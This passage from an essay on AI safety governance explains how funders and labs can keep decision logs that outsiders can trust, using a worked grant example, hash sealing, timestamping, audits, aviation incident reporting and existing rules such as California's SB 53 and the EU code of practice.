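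The comment is more valuable as a record made at the time. Christiano had ranked hastening dangerous AI last among five ways his research might turn out badly, and the comment gave him a specific reason to think he was underestimating it. Anyone judging decisions he made after May 2021 can fairly ask what he did about that warning.

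## Keeping decision logs that outsiders can trust

To find out what Christiano did about that warning, an assessor would need to know which projects he considered after May 2021, why he chose the ones he did, and whether the warning came up. A decision log would show this, unlike a list of predictions, because it also records the alternatives, the reasons, the information available at the time and any dissent.

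Predictions show how well people foresaw the results of an action, while the rest of the log shows how well they decided. For example, the list of alternatives shows whether a funder looked at any better options. It also helps settle the baseline by showing where the money would probably have gone otherwise.

### A one-page log

Suppose Mara's foundation is deciding whether to pay for safety work at Tern, which has grown into a frontier lab. The middle column below is a template for any safety action, and the last column is Mara's log.

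| Field | What to write | Mara's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The action, its cost, who decides and when | Give Tern $4 million over two years for eight people to test whether its models hide abilities. The director decides on 14 January 2027. |
| Alternatives | Every option that somebody seriously considered | Pay an outside evaluator to run the tests; fund a university team; keep the money. |
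| Information | What the foundation read, and what it asked for but didn't get | Tern's proposal; calls with five engineers. Tern refused to show us its safety budget. |
| Reasons | Why this option beat the others | Tern lets outsiders test only released models, and we are more worried about the unreleased ones. |
| Conflicts of interest | Personal and financial ties | Mara worked at Tern until 2024. |
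| Baseline | What will happen without the action | Tern hires two testers instead of eight. |
| Expected benefit | Best estimate and range | Worth 4 extra weeks of preparation (0 to 8). |
| Expected side effects | Acceleration first, then anything else | Powerful AI arrives 2 weeks sooner (0 to 4), because the tests show engineers where models fail. |
| Chance of net harm | One figure | 33 per cent |
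| Dissent | The dissenter's own words, and the reply | Priya: "Tern will train on the tests. I expect 5 weeks of acceleration and would pay the evaluator." Director: "The contract forbids training on them." |
| Predictions | Forecasts, and the result that would count as a reversal | 60 per cent that the team's findings lead Tern to change or delay a release by the end of 2028. If they don't, and Tern credits the tests with improving a model, we will treat the grant as probably net-negative. |
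| Review | A date and a reviewer | 1 March 2029, by somebody whom Priya and the director both accept. |

The 33 per cent comes from the same bell-curve calculation as the figure for Omar's test. The best estimates add up to a gain of 2 weeks, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. With Priya's figure for acceleration, the grant would cause a net loss of one week.

Suppose that by 2029 Tern has trained on the tests and brought powerful AI five weeks closer. Without the log, the foundation could say that nobody foresaw this, and its staff might sincerely remember it that way. The log shows that Priya foresaw it and that the director responded to her concern. An assessor can then ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the contract, and whether the foundation could have enforced it.

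Priya should write her own entry, because the person who overruled her would probably make her objection sound weaker. The log should also record information the foundation failed to get. If Tern cut its own testing budget when the grant arrived, an assessor will want to know whether anyone at the foundation asked about that budget.

### Whether listing reasons reduces hindsight bias

A log gives later readers the original estimates, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. It might also reduce bias in their own judgement by showing them why people once expected a different outcome. The experimental evidence for this second benefit is encouraging but limited.

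In 1988, the psychologist Hal Arkes and his colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's case history and three possible diagnoses. They told some participants which diagnosis was correct, then asked what probability they would have given it without knowing. Some participants first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right, and fewer of them showed hindsight bias.

A log should ask for one or two serious ways a grant could do harm, not a long list, because asking for more can backfire. Lawrence Sanna and his colleagues reported in 2002 that people who listed ten ways the war between the British and the Gurkhas could have gone differently found the actual result more inevitable than people who listed two did. Thinking of ten was hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended any other way.

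In both experiments, people listed their reasons after learning the outcome. Reasons written years earlier might work better, because the outcome can't have influenced them, or worse, because the reader didn't have to think of them.

### Sealing a log without publishing it

A foundation that doesn't want Tern to read Mara's log in 2027 can keep the log private and still prove later that nobody rewrote it. It can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Even a small edit to the file changes the hash completely. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

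The procedure has five steps:

1. Mara saves the finished log as a file, with a line of random characters at the end.
2. She computes the file's hash.
3. She publishes the hash with a date, before the foundation signs the contract.
4. The foundation keeps several copies of the exact file, because merely opening and resaving a document can change its hash.
5. At the review, the foundation releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

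Without the random characters, someone who knew the template could try to guess the entry by hashing likely versions and checking whether one matched.

*Notarial timestamps savings in logs management via Merkle trees* (2021) explains why the seal holds. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a file, so the foundation can't publish a made-up hash now and write a log to fit it later. It is also impossible to find a different file with the same hash as Mara's.

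Outsiders also need to be able to trust the date. *GovernR* (2023) describes how to establish it, either by printing the hash in a newspaper or by having a timestamp authority sign the hash together with the time. *Decentralized Trusted Timestamping using the Crypto Currency Bitcoin* (Gipp, Meuschke and Gernandt, 2015) presents a free service that stores hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger, which no single organisation controls.

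Using two of these methods is sensible for a log that will stay sealed for years, in case one fails. AI companies have recently made discoveries about cryptography. According to the White House, these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but a log sealed today may have to last until 2036.

### What a seal can't prove

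A matching hash proves that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that its author recorded the decision honestly and completely. If Mara left out Priya's objection, the hash would still match.

A seal also doesn't prove that the log came before the decision, so an assessor should compare its date with independent evidence of when the decision was made, such as the date of the first payment.

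The most serious gap is that the foundation may have sealed other logs. Three yes-or-no predictions can turn out in eight ways, so a dishonest foundation could seal eight logs, one for each outcome, and later reveal only the one that got everything right. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how AI models turn written theories into computer programs, used both a timestamp authority and Bitcoin, and acknowledges a similar limit. Its seals make tampering with the declared experiment detectable, but they can't show that a dishonest experimenter made no undisclosed requests to the model.

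A public register removes much of the temptation. The foundation announces in advance that it will seal exactly one log per grant, numbers each log, and includes the previous log's hash in each new one. *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* explains that inserting a document into the middle of such a chain unnoticed would require extensive collusion. If the foundation must correct a log, it should keep the old one and cite its hash in the new one.

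The foundation could still keep a second, secret chain, but it would have to explain why it had announced only the first.

### Leaving a copy with an outsider, or letting an auditor in

A foundation can also deposit the log with a law firm, a university library or anyone else its critics trust. Unlike a hash, a deposited copy preserves the log's contents if the foundation loses the file or decides not to release it. The foundation can instruct the holder to publish the log on a fixed date, whatever the results. But the holder could leak the log, and sees only what the foundation hands over.

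An auditor can also compare the log with emails, minutes and what the people involved remember. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of frontier labs need access to governance records and staff as well as to models. They suggest detecting selective disclosure by sampling logs at random, comparing private documents with public ones, and giving employees a protected way to report what is missing.

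| | Published hash | Deposited copy | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals later changes to the log | Yes | Yes, if the holder is honest | Only if the auditor has an earlier copy or hash |
| Makes the log available if its owner refuses | No | Yes | No, though the auditor can report the refusal |
| Reveals a second log | No | Only if the same holder has both | Sometimes |
| Tests whether the log is honest | No | No | Partly |

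Even an auditor can miss a great deal at a large company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The inference is fairer when the company agreed to the audit beforehand, because an innocent company has few reasons to withhold a log it had promised to show.

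A full audit would be excessive for most grants. A small foundation could publish hashes and deposit copies at almost no cost, and hire an auditor only for grants to frontier labs. Within a lab, an internal audit team that answers to the board could check the logs routinely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that audits of governance, such as who can approve or override a release, cost less than audits of models and stay accurate for longer. Outsiders would have less reason to trust such a team, since the company employs it.

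### How logs go wrong

People who expect critics to read a log tend to write it for those critics. They list respectable alternatives that nobody considered and objections that are easy to answer. Sealing the log for several years helps a little, because the people who wrote it may have left the foundation by the time it opens. It helps more if the reviewer can compare the log with what the foundation said publicly when it made the decision.

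Vagueness is a subtler way to avoid being wrong. "There is some risk that this will advance capabilities" is consistent with a delay, no effect or a six-month acceleration. Before sealing the log, Mara could ask a colleague which results would contradict each entry. If the colleague can't think of any for an entry, Mara should rewrite that entry.

An organisation can also keep honest, precise logs and then delete the embarrassing ones. Suppose a foundation has made 20 grants and deleted 8 of the logs. If it chooses which logs to show, an outsider will see 12 good ones. If the outsider instead picks five at random from a numbered register of all 20 grants, the chance of requesting at least one missing log is 95 per cent. If the foundation deletes only its worst two logs, that chance falls to 45 per cent, leaving it a 55 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

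Lawyers may advise against keeping a log. Brockman's private journal became evidence against OpenAI in court, which gives executives a reason to discuss their doubts by phone rather than write them down. A court can still order the owner of a sealed log to hand it over.

Some of the most useful log entries are also the most legally risky. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under competition law over alleged coordination to slow development. A lab that logged "we expect our rivals to delay too if we do" would be making a good, testable prediction about the effect of its delay, but it might also be giving those plaintiffs evidence.

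### What aviation does about fear

In 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a scheme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

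Pilots evidently trust the scheme, since they and other aviation workers have sent in roughly two million reports. The number of lives this has saved is much harder to estimate. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but for many reasons. After the same 1974 crash, for instance, the FAA required large airliners to carry devices that warn of approaching ground.

Reporting schemes can also miss most of what they are meant to catch. In 2012, inspectors from the US health department found that hospital staff hadn't reported 86 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, mostly because they didn't consider the events reportable. Protection from punishment wouldn't fix that. Engineers at an AI lab who regard a faster model as a success might report nothing about acceleration, even if the lab promised them complete immunity. Mara's template therefore includes a question specifically about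 acceleration.

AI workers have asked for something similar to the aviation scheme. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes a June 2024 letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow, because it covers illegal activity and many AI risks weren't yet regulated.

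Aviation's division of labour would suit decision logs better than its immunity. An independent body could hold the logs, as NASA holds aviation's safety reports, and publish lessons without naming anyone. But legislators may be unwilling to grant immunity for deliberate decisions such as founding a lab or approving a grant. A narrower rule that stopped courts from using a candid log to prove fault, but still let them use emails and contracts, might be easier to defend. It would, however, deprive people with a genuine grievance of some of their best evidence.

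### Records that companies already have to keep

Three existing arrangements make frontier labs write down some of what an assessor needs, but none was designed for judging whether an action did net harm.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Usually every three months, they must send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. They may redact what they publish but must keep the full version for five years.

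The published reasons for changing a framework are the closest thing in the law to a decision log, though companies don't have to mention alternatives or dissent. A company that lies about its compliance risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the law doesn't cover an action that brings dangerous AI forward by eight weeks, because it defines a catastrophic risk by what a single incident could do, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

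That may change. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for independent testing throughout a model's development and for a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. To enforce such a cap, the state would presumably need records of how much each lab's models contribute to the next ones. Those records would be excellent evidence of acceleration.

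The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a log. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that releases one of the most advanced models gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. Those conditions resemble the reversal condition in Mara's log. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them, and the public gets at most a summary.

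Two other parts of the code bear on acceleration. Companies report changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new design that greatly improves the state of the art. They also estimate when one of their models will reach the next level of danger. If a lab's estimate moved up from June to April just after it adopted a new safety technique, an assessor would have good reason to ask why. The code doesn't require companies to estimate how much they speed up their rivals.

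The code is weaker on preventing later changes to records. Signatories have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk management, but they may leave the records scattered and compile them only when the AI Office asks. Someone who compiles a file in 2029 about a decision from 2027 will already know how it turned out. The code requires companies to keep technical documentation for ten years after a model's release but sets no such period for the records of key decisions.

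The newest arrangement is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

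The auditors will assess whether a company's safety controls work and will report to the board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. Auditors could read decision records, but the accord gives them no reason to look for side effects such as acceleration.

Outsiders may not learn much of what the auditors find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a separate dispute over evaluators working inside the labs. According to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts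 confidential information but lets evaluators disclose that it has made major redactions.

| Arrangement | What companies record | Who can see it | Does it cover acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk frameworks, reasons for changing them, summaries of risk assessments | The public, and the state for internal use of models | No |
| EU code of practice | Why the risks are acceptable, how the company decided, when it expects more dangerous models | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | Partly |
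| White House accord | Whether safety controls work | The company's board committee | No |

All three apply only to companies that develop or supply AI. None of them requires a foundation that gives Tern $4 million to record its reasons, or a researcher choosing between two projects to do so. For many of the actions people in AI safety argue about, a log will exist only if somebody decides to keep one.
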